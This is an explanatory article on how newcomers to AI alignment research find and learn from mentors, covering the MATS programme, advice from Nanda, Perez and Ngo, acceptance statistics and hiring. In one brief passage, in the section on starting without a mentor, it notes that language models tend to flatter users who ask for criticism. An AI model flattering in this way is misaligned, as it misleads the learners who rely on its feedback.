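# Finding a research mentor as a new AI alignment researcher

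## The advice to find a mentor, and who gives it

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people want and how to tell when they don't. The field is small and young. In much of the work, a researcher asks a narrow question about a language model's behaviour or inner workings, runs experiments for some weeks or months, and writes a paper. Newcomers mostly learn this by doing it, and the advice they hear most often is to do it under a mentor, an experienced researcher who gives them regular feedback on a current project, usually at least once a week.

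Neel Nanda, Ethan Perez and Richard Ngo have each given a well-known version of the advice. Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which studies how AI models work by examining their internal computations. Perez works at the AI company Anthropic, and Ngo is an alignment researcher. All three have been mentors in the same programme, MATS, so it helps to know what MATS is when weighing their advice.

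### MATS

MATS pairs newcomers with alignment mentors for about three months. It began in late 2021 as a trial by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, with one mentor, Evan Hubinger. Participants were paid to work through Hubinger's reading list for six weeks, at ten hours a week, and each then rewrote and expanded an existing piece of alignment writing. Hubinger judged the results to decide who would do original research with him. Open Philanthropy, an early funder, described the research stage as a two-month programme under a mentor's supervision. A year after the trial, *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort* listed 17 mentors, including Nanda and Ngo.

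MATS first stood for ML (machine learning) Alignment Theory Scholars. The founders meant "theory" literally and wanted people who would reason about alignment from first principles rather than run experiments. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) still used nearly the same name, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, the letters now stand for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security.

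The people MATS accepts are called fellows ("scholars" in older documents). Each fellow belongs to a stream, which is one mentor's or team's group with its own research agenda. The next cohort runs from 19 January to 10 April 2027 in Berkeley and London, at 40 hours a week for 12 weeks. MATS pays fellows $1,600 a week, or $19,200 in total, and covers travel, housing and weekday lunches and dinners. It also gives each fellow $24,000 of computing. Fellows with a strong project and their mentor's endorsement can get funding for a further 6 or 12 months. Terms vary by cohort. For autumn 2026, MATS offered ten weeks instead of twelve as part of a move to three cohorts a year (*MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*).

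Besides a mentor, a MATS fellow gets an income, an office full of people doing similar work, and a research manager, a staff member who meets most fellows weekly and helps when a project stalls. People who praise the programme may therefore be praising these things rather than the mentorship.

### A mentor's week

Mentors put in a small share of the hours. MATS promises at least one hour a week, with messages in between. In a 2025 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Nanda said he takes on eight fellows about every six months, puts them in pairs, and meets each pair for an hour and a half once a week, which he can fit into one evening. He had sixteen at the time because he is not very good at getting people to move on. He doesn't write their code and often doesn't read it. He contributes judgement about what to do next, which takes him little time and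 which a beginner would find hard to replace.

Perez wants more contact between meetings. In his norms for outside collaborators, he asks for a short written update after each full day of work, covering what the person did, what they will do next and what is blocking them. He also asks them to prepare slides for the weekly meeting, with concrete results and a ranked list of proposed next steps, and to book a one-to-one call every four weeks, even if they have nothing to discuss. He writes that people book too few meetings with him and almost never too many. In MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, Dan Valentine, a former fellow who now works at Anthropic, recalls that Perez also got his group access to more models and a larger computing budget, and introduced them to future collaborators.

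Elsewhere the group does more of the daily supervision. According to a stream description on the MATS site, one mentor holds a weekly meeting on direction and priorities, leaves discussion of experiments and code to the other people on the project, and is on call for anything that blocks them. MATS says that each project in the stream shared by Anthropic's mentors has a primary mentor, who makes the main decisions at the project's milestones. In *Apply to MATS 8.0*, the organisers told applicants to expect mentors to vary widely in how far they steer the choice of project, how closely they look at details and how often they can meet.

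### How strong the advice is

The advice to find a mentor can rest on any of three claims: that a mentor helps a lot, that a mentor is the fastest route to becoming a good researcher, or that a mentor is necessary. Newcomers who believe a mentor is necessary may put off research until they find one, while those who believe only that a mentor helps a lot will look for one while doing research.

Everyone quoted here makes the first claim. Nanda makes it at greatest length, in a guide to entering mechanistic interpretability that he updated in September 2025. He writes that a good mentor is "an incredible accelerator" and that finding one should be "a major priority". As evidence, he says he was surprised, when he started supervising, by how much difference a weekly check-in made. He also points to the PhD. He considers academia dysfunctional, but thinks there is a reason it still trains people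 through something close to apprenticeship.

Alex Turner and Alex Cloud, who run a MATS stream together, are just as warm about mentorship. In *Apply for Alignment Mentorship from TurnTrout and Alex Cloud*, they write that they help fellows tap into latent abilities, and they list former mentees who now hold good jobs, including Cloud, who went from mentee to co-mentor in a single round. They claim that their mentorship helps, but they don't compare it with other ways of learning.

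Ngo's 2023 career advice is the most directive. He says that anyone with little research experience should make finding the best possible mentor their main priority, for instance in a professor's lab or through an internship at an AI company. His best-known phrase, that alignment is "mentorship-constrained", describes a shortage in the field, which doesn't establish how much any one newcomer would gain from being mentored. Ngo also thought that most of the best mentors were not yet working on alignment, so a newcomer might do better with a mentor outside the field who would be glad to supervise something relevant to it.

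The second claim, about speed, comes mainly from Perez, who hedges it. In tips he published in 2024, he calls close mentorship "maybe the fastest path to become an expert in a domain". He says a lot of evidence supports this but describes none of it, and he recommends a book on learning from mentors. He is writing about expertise in general rather than alignment. The remark appears among his working norms for people already on his projects, so its purpose is to get them to make good use of a mentor they have. Elsewhere in the tips, Perez gives much of the credit to practice. He writes that he was bad at implementing ideas quickly even six months into doing research, and he thinks most people could do well on most of his criteria after 6 to 18 months of trying.

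Nanda thinks research taste, the learned judgement about which problems, experiments and results are worth pursuing, is much faster to pick up with a mentor. He doesn't say the same of writing code or running a first experiment, where a learner can usually see within hours whether it worked.

None of these authors makes the third claim, and Ngo rejects it. He writes that people do occasionally start doing great work without any mentorship, and that anyone excited by the idea should feel free to try, preferably in a kind of research where results come back quickly. Nanda wrote most of his guide for readers without a mentor. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, he treated having one as partly luck, saying that people "not lucky enough to have that" can take on unambitious projects, such as small improvements to published papers, and drop them if they go badly. He also put his own career down mostly to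 luck, since he entered a tiny field just before it grew.

Nanda also comes closest to dissenting. He told 80,000 Hours that the field still needs people who can set new research agendas, and that a PhD is often a better place to learn this than a company, because students can do what they like and get little support. He said that being left alone for a while can be one of the best ways to learn to lead, and that some people thrive on it, but he knows many who were miserable. If he is right, close supervision could quickly teach someone to carry out a project well but leave them with too little practice at choosing one.

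He also warns in the guide that many mentors are not great researchers or have taste that doesn't suit the subfield. He says famous PhD supervisors are often the worst, because they are too busy or not good at developing people, and he recommends that applicants question a supervisor's current students in private before they commit. He thinks fairly junior people can mentor well, since even someone who joined his team in the past six months has useful advice for a beginner and is more likely to have time to give it.

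### Starting without a mentor

Nanda calls mechanistic interpretability an unusually easy field to learn alone. Teaching material is plentiful, the experiments need only modest computing, and results come back fast. His guide sets out three stages:

1. Learn the basics, for one month at most. He means a full-time month of about 200 hours, and people learning part-time can take longer. The learner codes a transformer (the kind of neural network behind today's language models) from scratch, practises a handful of standard techniques for inspecting a model, and reads broadly without going deep. Spending months on papers before writing any code is, he says, a common mistake.
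2. Do small projects of one to five days each, for two to four weeks. A typical one replicates a published result and extends it a little. These are throwaway projects, and the learner spends at least an hour after each working out what went wrong and what to do differently.
3. Work up to full projects through sprints of one or two weeks. At the end of a sprint the default is to switch to something else, unless the work is going very well. Sprints that succeed become public write-ups, and the learner begins to practise coming up with ideas.

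A full-time learner on this schedule reaches the third stage in about two months and doesn't need a mentor before then. Nanda puts the skills with the fastest feedback first. A beginner finds out in minutes whether code runs, but may need months to find out whether a research idea was good. For the slower skills, he tells people to "cheat" by extending someone else's paper instead of inventing a problem. Working alone at the start is compatible with looking for a mentor, since he thinks public work is the best credential a newcomer can show to one.

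In the meantime, he suggests getting criticism from language models. Because they tend to flatter, he advises learners to pretend that a friend wrote the text and wants brutal honesty. He expected this part of the guide to go out of date quickly, and newer models have since replaced the ones he recommended.

It is less clear how far the plan applies to the rest of alignment. Ngo, too, thought mechanistic interpretability was much easier to do outside the big AI companies than scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise models on tasks that people struggle to check. Valentine's account of Perez also suggests this. A beginner can work through tutorials alone, but Valentine's group got extra models and a larger computing budget through their mentor.

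### Experience and interest

Nearly everyone quoted here recruits newcomers. *Apply to MATS 9.0* advertises Nanda, Perez, Ngo and Turner as mentors. Nanda's guide opens with an invitation to apply to his stream, and Turner and Cloud's remarks come from a recruiting post. Mentors also benefit, because they become co-authors on papers that fellows do most of the work on and can assess possible colleagues over a long period. Arthur Conmy, who runs the applied interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is a former fellow of Nanda's.

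The same involvement also makes their opinion worth having. Nanda had mentored about 50 people by the time of the interview, enough to notice where beginners get stuck. His experience is weaker evidence of how those people would have done without him, because mentors mostly see people who have a mentor. He also told 80,000 Hours that he tries to pick fellows who can already work fairly well on their own, who are the most likely to have managed without him.

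Self-interest doesn't explain all of the advice, though. Ngo sends people to professors outside the field. Nanda asks would-be mentees to write to someone less prominent than himself, and tells readers to finish their first projects before they have a supervisor.

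## How a mentor teaches research taste and project choice

Nanda says research taste guides every project decision without an obvious right answer, not just the choice of problem. He thinks people mostly learn taste, though talent also matters, and he divides taste into three parts.

Intuition is the gut sense that an idea is promising, or that a line of work is becoming an unproductive tangent. The conceptual framework is knowledge of the field that a researcher can reason with explicitly. In mechanistic interpretability, it includes how a transformer works and what each standard technique can and can't reveal. The strategic picture is an understanding of which problems in the wider field matter, what people have already tried, and what would count as new. The parts work together, so a researcher who feels that an explanation is too neat can use the framework to work out why and then design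 an experiment to check.

Nanda sometimes adds conviction, the willingness to stick with an idea through bad weeks. He is wary of it because people tend to become confident in their ideas well before the ideas are any good. Many of the people he mentors start far too attached to a flawed idea, and he finds watching a few exciting ideas fail helps them a lot.

### Why taste is slow to learn alone

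It can take months to learn whether a project was a good choice, and even then the result is hard to interpret, since a project may fail because the idea was bad, the researcher carried it out badly, or they were unlucky. Someone who finishes four projects a year gets only four such results to learn from.

Nanda compares learning research taste to training a neural network. Working alone is like reinforcement learning, because the researcher tries things and waits for a reward. Having a mentor is closer to supervised learning, where each training example comes with its answer. A newcomer can ask whether to run experiment A or B and get an experienced opinion immediately. A mentor who answers five such questions a week gives sixty opinions over a twelve-week programme, though these are not experimental results.

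Papers are another source of examples, and anyone can use them. Nanda suggests pausing after a paper's introduction to predict the methods and main results. But failed projects seldom become papers, so the sample is skewed, and authors rarely explain the options they rejected. Nanda also warns beginners against assuming that everything in a paper was done for a good reason. Beginners who have a mentor can ask whether a particular choice made sense.

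### What a mentor does

Nanda's guide lists many things a good mentor does, and much of the list amounts to supplying judgement the newcomer doesn't have yet.

A mentor often starts by supplying the newcomer's first project idea. Coming up with good ideas is the slowest skill to learn, so this lets the newcomer practise carrying out research first. Once the work is under way, there are usually more possible experiments than time to run them, and the mentor helps to rank them. Nanda thinks the quality of these choices separates great researchers from mediocre ones.

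A mentor also pushes people to change direction, which Nanda considers one of the most valuable things he does for his MATS fellows. As a rule of thumb, he advises everyone to try another approach after five hours without learning anything new, and to seriously consider doing something else after two days. Such rules are hard to apply alone because the person deciding has grown attached to the project.

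A mentor can point to the relevant prior papers and to the baselines, the simpler methods that a new one has to beat. For example, if someone has found a way to change a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity, readers will ask whether rewording the prompt would have had the same effect. A mentor also knows which lines of research the field has largely abandoned. Nanda often sees newcomers take these up because they can't tell from the literature that people have moved on.

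Once there are results, the mentor looks for flaws in them. Nanda's guide gives an example of what this can catch. Some researchers had proposed making a model forget unwanted knowledge by pushing its internal activity in a direction they thought was meaningful. Follow-up work found that a random direction worked just as well, because a push of that size broke the model. Trying a random direction is easy, but a researcher who already has a plausible explanation for why a method works may not think of it.

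Finally, a mentor can name skills that the newcomer didn't know were skills, such as knowing when hasty code is good enough or exploring a confusing result without getting stuck. Nanda's list also includes help with writing, accountability, and a reference for later job applications.

### Exercises for copying a mentor's judgement

A newcomer can accept all this help and learn little from it. If the mentor ranks the experiments every week and the fellow runs them, the paper will probably be better, but the fellow may not get better at ranking experiments. Nanda recommends exercises for using the help as practice, and credits Chris Olah, a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, with inspiring them.

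Before each meeting, the newcomer writes a list of questions and predicts the mentor's answers. They then ask the questions, and where a prediction was wrong, they ask the mentor to explain their thinking. Nanda also recommends paraphrasing the mentor's reasoning back to them and asking what is missing, which he calls one of his most effective tactics for learning from people.

His exercise for project choice starts with spending at least an hour listing ideas in a blank document, aiming for twenty or more. The newcomer privately rates each idea out of ten before looking at the mentor's ratings, because anyone who has seen the mentor's score will find it hard to give an independent one.

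Here is an invented example with five ideas:

| Idea | Newcomer's rating | Mentor's rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| D | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The gaps total 12, a mean of 2.4. Ideas A and C account for 9 of the 12 points, so those are the two to discuss. The newcomer's average rating is 5.6 and the mentor's is 5.2, so the newcomer isn't too easily impressed in general. But their favourite idea is the mentor's least favourite, and working alone they would probably have started with it. Perhaps the mentor knows that A depends on data nobody has, or that C would settle a question that several teams are stuck on. The newcomer can use reasons like these, unlike bare scores, to judge the next list.

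If the mean gap falls to 1 after a few months, the newcomer has learned to predict the mentor's ratings, but both of them could still be wrong. To check, they would have to keep the ratings and compare them with how the projects turned out, which would still leave the ratings of unpursued ideas untested.

Nanda's own record shows this limit. He used to be excited about reverse engineering models completely and now thinks that hope is basically doomed. His list of past fads includes his own work on toy models trained to do arithmetic-like tasks. He adds the recent run of small improvements to sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating a model's internal activity into more readable pieces, and he was involved in some of those papers too. A fellow who had matched his ratings perfectly a few years ago would have copied these enthusiasms. Learning his reasons as well would have made it easier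 to notice when those reasons stopped applying.

### Perez's routine

Perez says the main thing in learning from a mentor is to build a strong mental model of what the mentor would say, for instance about next steps or the weak points in a result. He doesn't set prediction exercises, but the near-daily written updates and weekly slides he asks of outside collaborators give them much the same practice.

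Perez wants collaborators to propose the next steps themselves because they have looked at the results most closely, and because other people find it easier to rank a list than to come up with one. Proposing first also makes newcomers commit to a view before hearing his, as in Nanda's exercises. When this works, Perez says, their proposals are better than his own would have been, and he more or less just approves them.

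The written updates cover the days between meetings. Perez doesn't answer all of them, and a reply can take a week, but skimming them lets him catch someone spending time on something that doesn't matter. He asks for the full details of each experiment, because if one or two are missing he may be unable to interpret the result, and he might not see the clarification for another twelve hours. He also thinks full-time people should usually meet their other collaborators without him at least once a week. One of his fellows, commenting on the tips, agreed with his complaint that people book too few calls with him, and added that they underrate how much it helps to tell him more than seems necessary.

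Perez has also published rough weights for what makes a strong collaborator in his kind of work, which is highly experimental research on language models and doesn't include interpretability:

| What he looks for | Weight |
|---|---|
| Implementing ideas quickly | 45% |
| Getting things to work | 25% |
| Day-to-day direction of the project | 10% |
| High-level direction | 10% |
| Communicating clearly | 5% |
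| Other, such as being a good teammate | 5% |

Execution, the top two rows, makes up 70% and direction only 20%. Perez sets a high bar for speed. At best, a collaborator tells him whether an idea worked the day after they agree on it. He admits that he began meeting some of his criteria only recently, after five years of research, and that he still doesn't meet others.

Taste still matters to him, but he says he gives execution more weight for junior people because he often sets the direction of their projects. Some of the 70% is also taste, since he counts choosing good next steps between meetings as part of getting things to work. Speed also helps people develop taste. Perez advises keeping frequent experiments under about sixteen hours, so that a researcher can run one overnight, read the results in the morning and set up the next by evening. This routine gives daily feedback on the previous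 day's choice, and Perez says that people who run a lot of experiments get much better at picking them.

The routine gives a beginner less practice at choosing the project, which makes Nanda's rating exercise a useful addition.

In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, fellows rated their own improvement on a ten-point scale. They reported average gains of 1.35 points in research taste, 1.53 in depth of technical skill, and 1.93 in breadth of knowledge. The smaller gain in taste fits Nanda's view that taste comes slowly. But these ratings are weak evidence, because people with little taste are poor judges of how much they have, and some may rate themselves lower as they discover what they had been missing.

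### Mentors with poor taste

All of this assumes the mentor's judgement is worth copying. Nanda warns that many mentors' judgement isn't. A newcomer may struggle to tell, because recognising good research taste in others requires having some already.

If many newcomers copy the same few people, a mistake can also spread through the field. In an online discussion of MATS recruitment, one commenter recalled that a third to a half of the projects in the programme's fifth cohort were in mechanistic interpretability. The commenter thought the field would be meaningfully worse off today if MATS had kept sending strong engineers into that work who lacked the skills to evaluate it and deferred to a particular set of senior researchers. MATS later moved away from that concentration.

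### The dispute over shallow projects

In 2025 Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, published *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post arguing that the field should give more credit to people who start organisations. Much of the discussion in the comments turned to what MATS fellows were learning.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, wrote that by the end of a MATS programme half the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. He said they might be better machine learning researchers than the early fellows, but thought they were obviously worse contributors to the field. He also thought that almost nobody on the MATS staff was a great researcher, and that this made it much harder for them to steer the programme.

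Habryka was complaining about what Nanda calls the strategic picture. Kidd's answer was mostly about technical ability, which he said had risen steadily, judging by mentors' ratings, a coding test and the jobs fellows went on to. From his own experience, he thought the claim about half the fellows was incorrect. He did expect that the average fellow now spent much more time on experiments, relative to reading about strategy, than three years earlier, and he was glad of it. MATS had tried strategy workshops and reading groups many times, but fellows showed little interest. He said most of the technical mentors Habryka admires seem to care mainly about research ability and think that "strategy/research taste can be learned on the job".

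Habryka agreed that people can often learn it on the job. He was more worried about recruiting people who don't care about the risk. He also said that most of the MATS mentors he thinks are doing good research don't necessarily know what is most important for the field. This last point is the more serious objection to Kidd's reply, because a mentor who is good at experiments can teach a fellow intuition and technique without having a strategic picture to pass on.

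Neither had measured what fellows understood. The closest evidence came from a fellow who had been in both the fourth and eighth cohorts and called Habryka's claim "sadly somewhat true". This fellow had met people in the eighth cohort who seemed never to have thought about existential risk, but believed that most were very concerned about it. In an informal poll, a significant minority appeared to have pre-ordered a new book on the subject by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk. This suggests that "half" is too high, although people can worry about a risk without being able to explain it. The fellow suggested a short test, taken without internet access or language models, with questions such as why training might lead a system to seek power. Another commenter objected that people can do valuable work, such as building tools for alignment researchers, without believing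 in the risk.

A MATS mentor commenting on Kidd's post thought a large majority of the projects at a recent cohort's poster session were fairly shallow, and saw few that were even heading towards deep scientific work. The mentor accepted that three months is a short time but also blamed incentives, because fellows' careers benefit most from output that other people can easily recognise, even when mentors want them to spend their time thinking. The mentor had spent a three-month internship in 2017 with the alignment researcher Owain Evans mostly sitting and thinking. It produced only some blog posts, but the mentor thought it had probably encouraged deeper thinking later. Another commenter added that MATS fellows are competing for extension funding, which makes it hard to interest them in strategy.

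If the mentor is right, the incentives could distort fellows' taste as well as their output, because fellows who get credit for what they can show after twelve weeks may come to prefer questions that fit into twelve weeks. But Nanda and Perez both want beginners to work on projects that give quick results, because they expect beginners to learn that way. A shallow first project is a problem only if the researcher keeps choosing shallow projects.

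According to *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, fellows who stayed on generally felt that they had only started to build momentum in the ten weeks of the main programme and were far from having publishable results. Many said that the extension is often the only place where fellows produce work that outsiders can recognise. This supports the mentor's point that three months is too short for deep work, and suggests that pressure to produce output quickly doesn't always work.

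The pressure also varies between streams. The mentor who complained about shallow projects had chosen people for the latest cohort who seemed happy to sit and think for the whole period, and was waiting to see how it went. In his MATS stream description, *Richard Ngo*, Ngo asks only that fellows aim for a clear conceptual understanding of something interesting. One fellow has studied a person's past, present and future selves as players in a game, with interests that only partly align. Ngo discusses project ideas with fellows and meets each of them for an hour or two a week, so they get regular feedback while doing much of the choosing themselves. Streams like this may be hard to find. One applicant who was new to AI and had no technical background wrote that most mentors seemed to want someone to test a very specific hypothesis.

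## How few mentored places there are, and how that shapes hiring

Most people who apply to a mentored research programme don't get in. By Kidd's figures, MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first took open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The rate fell because applications grew far faster than places.

### Applicants and places

MATS planned its summer 2026 cohort, its largest up to then, for 120 fellows and 100 mentors. An unsigned analysis, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, gives the numbers behind those places:

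| Stage, summer 2026 | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached mentors' review | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got an invitation to a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Made at least one stream's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

That is one offer for every 17 or 18 applicants. Nearly two-thirds of applicants never reached a mentor. Of the 804 who did, fewer than a quarter made at least one stream's ranked list, but two-thirds of those got an offer. The other 63 went on the waiting list.

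MATS didn't become easier to get into between 2025 and 2026, although 5.7% is higher than 4.3%. The 4.3% figure for 2025 counts everyone who submitted the first stage of an application. Kidd put the 2025 rate at about 7% of those who completed every stage, or about 100 of the 1,454 completed applications that MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists for that summer. It lists 878 for winter 2024-25, when MATS expected to take 80 fellows, or about 9%. The acceptance rate for completed applications therefore fell from about 9% to 7% to 5.7%, though the last drop is the least certain because MATS reorganised its application process for summer 2026.

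Other programmes have grown quickly too. Anthropic initially planned a pilot of 10 to 15 people for its Fellows Program, which pays fellows to work on safety research under its staff. More than 200 have taken part since early 2025, according to Anthropic's latest call for applications. The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), which is part-time and remote, offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, up from about 80 in an earlier round, when it planned to take just over 200 people. Pivotal, a smaller fellowship, grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025.

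*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) reviews what people in the field have published about hiring. It projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. Many of these programmes still accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

Many people apply to several programmes or try again, so their chance of finding a place differs from any one programme's acceptance rate. Someone with a 4% chance at each of five programmes would have about an 18% chance of at least one offer if the results were independent. The true figure is lower because the results aren't independent: the same weakness can lead all five programmes to reject someone. But admissions also involve some luck. Zurek points out that even the best ways of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well, and that reviewers with thousands of applications can't spend long on each.

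About a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants to MATS had applied before. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 15.2% of returning applicants made a ranked list, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. Some of that gap must exist because people who came close the first time have more reason to reapply. MATS encourages reapplying and says it routinely accepts people who have applied many times. Applications for summer 2027 open on 17 December 2026.

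### What is scarce

At MATS, more researchers have wanted to mentor than the program had room for. For winter 2024-25, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS had room for about 80 fellows. The share of mentor applicants it accepted fell from 100% in summer 2022 to 27% for winter 2026.

Mentored places are scarce partly because MATS vets its mentors. For winter 2024-25, it asked 12 advisers from safety nonprofits, AI companies, policy groups and grantmakers to rate the people applying to be mentors, and the median applicant got four reviews. MATS generally accepted anyone who averaged at least seven out of ten, and took some people between five and seven to keep a spread of research areas. The advisers recommended how many fellows each mentor should have, and for returning mentors MATS also considered ratings from past fellows and research managers.

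MATS calls its selection process a chain of trust, in which it chooses advisers, who choose mentors, who choose fellows. One commenter objected that outsiders couldn't check the chain, because MATS had published only summary statistics about the advisers. MATS later named some of them.

MATS turned away 73% of would-be mentors, though not necessarily because they were unfit. It set its cut-offs partly by how many fellows it wanted, so with more places it could have accepted some of them.

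In late 2024 Kidd told donors that MATS wanted to add mentors and fellows, at $35,000 per fellow, and that earlier donations had paid for about 11 extra places. At that price, taking the 143 fellows whom mentors wanted but MATS had no room for would have cost about $5 million. For comparison, Open Philanthropy recommended grants of $2.32 million for that cohort's research projects.

Places have since become more expensive. For winter 2027, the stipend and basic computing budget at MATS total $43,200, before housing, meals and travel, and fellows on technical tracks can receive up to twice the basic computing budget. An Anthropic fellow costs more. Rumage (2026), in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, puts the stipend at a little over $65,000 for four months and computing and other research costs at about $15,000 a month, for a total of roughly $125,000, not counting the mentor's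 time.

SPAR avoids most of these costs. Kidd said in late 2025 that its latest round had accepted about 300 people, roughly three times as many as MATS, and that a remote, part-time programme with no stipend is easier to grow. SPAR also draws on a wider pool of mentors, typically looking for those with the research experience of a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow and letting them commit two to ten hours a week. Even so, SPAR tells rejected applicants that mentors often have more strong candidates than openings.

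Staffing also limits the number of places, because MATS relies on research managers for support that mentors don't have time to give. Zurek found that research managers are particularly hard to hire, even though they don't need to be great researchers to do the job well. The move to three cohorts a year lets MATS use its offices and staff for more of the year.

Zurek found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, which a simple shortage of places doesn't explain. Either they can't find enough applicants who meet their standards, or their standards and selection methods exclude people who would have done well. Zurek thinks the field is losing promising people this way, but says the research behind the claim was still unpublished.

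Ngo's description of alignment as "mentorship-constrained" therefore needs some qualification. Plenty of researchers will mentor a newcomer for an hour a week if someone else pays for the place. Far fewer get high ratings from a programme's advisers, and even fewer can take responsibility for a junior employee.

### Why employers want people who need little supervision

In the last three months of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about who they wanted to hire. Their main complaint was a lack of senior people to supervise juniors. Even a well-funded organisation can't hire many juniors at once, because each senior researcher can supervise only a few before the quality drops.

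This is compatible with the surplus of mentors at MATS, where a mentor's commitment ends by default after about three months. An employer has to supervise a new researcher for as long as they stay, and a bad hire wastes salary and senior staff time. So organisations look for people who can work with little supervision from the start, which usually means people with experience. That makes it hard for newcomers to get a job with the supervision they need to gain experience.

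The shortage isn't the only obstacle. Some larger organisations had the capacity to take on more people, but internal limits on headcount stopped them.

Because hiring mistakes are so expensive, employers give the most weight to having worked with the candidate themselves, or to a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague. According to the interviewees, employers learn much more from these than from credentials or interviews, and more even than from publications. They learn little from ordinary academic references, since "every professor says their students are brilliant".

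Nanda says that normal reference culture, especially in the US, is "to basically lie", and that the amount of lying varies from place to place. A hiring manager can't interpret praise without knowing how freely the referee gives it. A manager who knows the mentor, and has perhaps hired one of the mentor's earlier fellows, can learn more from the same praise. The candidate is then a lower risk than a stranger with an equally good paper, even if they are no better.

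A mentor's reference can therefore help someone get a job whether or not the mentor taught them anything. A fellowship at the employer helps more, because the employer sees the work directly. More than a third of Anthropic's past fellows later joined the company full-time.

Three months may still be too short to judge a fellow. Some interviewees said they couldn't tell after a typical fellowship whether someone was independent or had only done well under close supervision, so they wanted longer evaluations. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people. They also suggested that every fellow leave with a structured assessment from their mentor, covering qualities such as research taste, speed and independence.

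References also seem to matter for getting a mentor. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that 250 of the summer 2026 applicants named a referee at an AI safety organisation, and 19.6% of them made a ranked list, compared with 7.2% of the other applicants. This doesn't show that the referee made the difference, since people who already know someone in the field have often done relevant work. Among applicants to the empirical track who reached mentors' review, having such a referee was a much weaker predictor of being ranked. Someone who knew only whether each of two applicants had such a referee would correctly guess which one a mentor had ranked about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

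The interviews are limited evidence. MATS chose the organisations and wrote up its impressions of the conversations without counting how many people held each view. It also benefits from the conclusion that fellowships are an important route into jobs. But Nanda, who hires for his own team, describes the same problem, and MATS reported the interviewees' complaint that three months is too short, even though it is unfavourable to MATS.

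### AI agents and junior work

Some interviewees at leading AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and that they were moving towards AI agents that build whole features on their own. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools than juniors. The seniors noticed when the AI's code was poorly designed and corrected it, while juniors often accepted the code and built on it until someone had to rewrite it.

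For this reason, organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people for technical execution. They expected research taste, strategic judgement and skill in directing AI systems to matter more. When they spoke to MATS, most still wanted what MATS calls Iterators, researchers who quickly run experiments on an agenda that someone else has set. But a majority of the technical organisations expected Connectors, who create new research directions, to become more valuable within two years.

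Zurek's spring 2026 review also reports that recent progress in AI has moved demand towards senior people. The review relies heavily on the MATS interviews on this point, so it isn't independent confirmation, and Zurek warns that much of the published information about hiring comes from MATS and Kidd. The forecasts have no track record yet. When a reader asked how well MATS's similar report from 2024 had held up, John Teichman, who conducted the interviews, replied that MATS hadn't formally assessed it. His impression was that AI companies still wanted Iterators, but increasingly ones with extremely good research taste.

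Fellowships were still expanding in 2026, so AI agents haven't yet reduced the number of mentored places. They could do so by changing what mentors gain from mentoring. SPAR, for instance, tells prospective mentors that they will get help with their projects. If an agent can run the same experiments overnight, a mentor who mainly wants more output has less reason to take on a beginner. Mentors who want to find future colleagues, or who enjoy teaching, would be less affected.

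For newcomers, this makes the slower skills more urgent. Agents can most easily speed up the quick implementation of ideas, the skill Perez weights most heavily. A beginner who uses agents to run more experiments can still make the mistake the interviewees described, accepting results without checking them. Nanda expects deep engineering skill, such as designing complex software and navigating a large codebase, to be much harder to automate than writing a quick experiment.

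### Finding a mentor outside the programmes

Nanda considers public work a newcomer's best credential, and it can start as a blog post. He thinks people overestimate how good work has to be to be worth turning into a paper. He says that if the research is good enough, it doesn't matter whether the author did it in a prestigious PhD programme or alone. Publishing or working in public is also among the most common recommendations in rejection letters from more than 20 organisations, according to *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026).

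Nanda recommends emailing a paper's first author rather than its famous last author. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work, while the last is often the senior researcher who leads the group. First authors also tend to get fewer emails. Nanda answers any request for mentorship by telling the sender to apply to his MATS stream. Josh Engels, who had recently joined Nanda's team, said in September 2025 that he would be happy to get more cold emails.

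The first email shouldn't ask for mentorship, which is a big commitment to make to a stranger. Nanda suggests asking for a conversation about the recipient's paper, or for feedback on project ideas. If that goes well, regular supervision may follow.

Suppose a newcomer repeats a paper's main experiment on two other models and finds that the result holds for only one. They write this up in two pages and send the first author a link, with a sentence about who they are and a single question about whether the author ever saw the result fail like this. The author can answer in a few minutes, and the newcomer has already shown that they can run an experiment and notice something odd. An intelligent remark about the paper would once have shown some effort too, but Nanda notes that language models have made such remarks easy to produce.

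He also advises putting the most impressive facts about yourself in the first sentence or two, keeping the email short, and moving any details to a linked document. He tends either to answer an email immediately or never look at it again, so he is more likely to reply to a question he can answer quickly.

Collaborators are much easier to find than mentors. Nanda suggests looking in local AI safety groups, at conferences and in online research communities. Other beginners can't offer experienced judgement, but they can spot errors and make it harder to work for weeks without direction.

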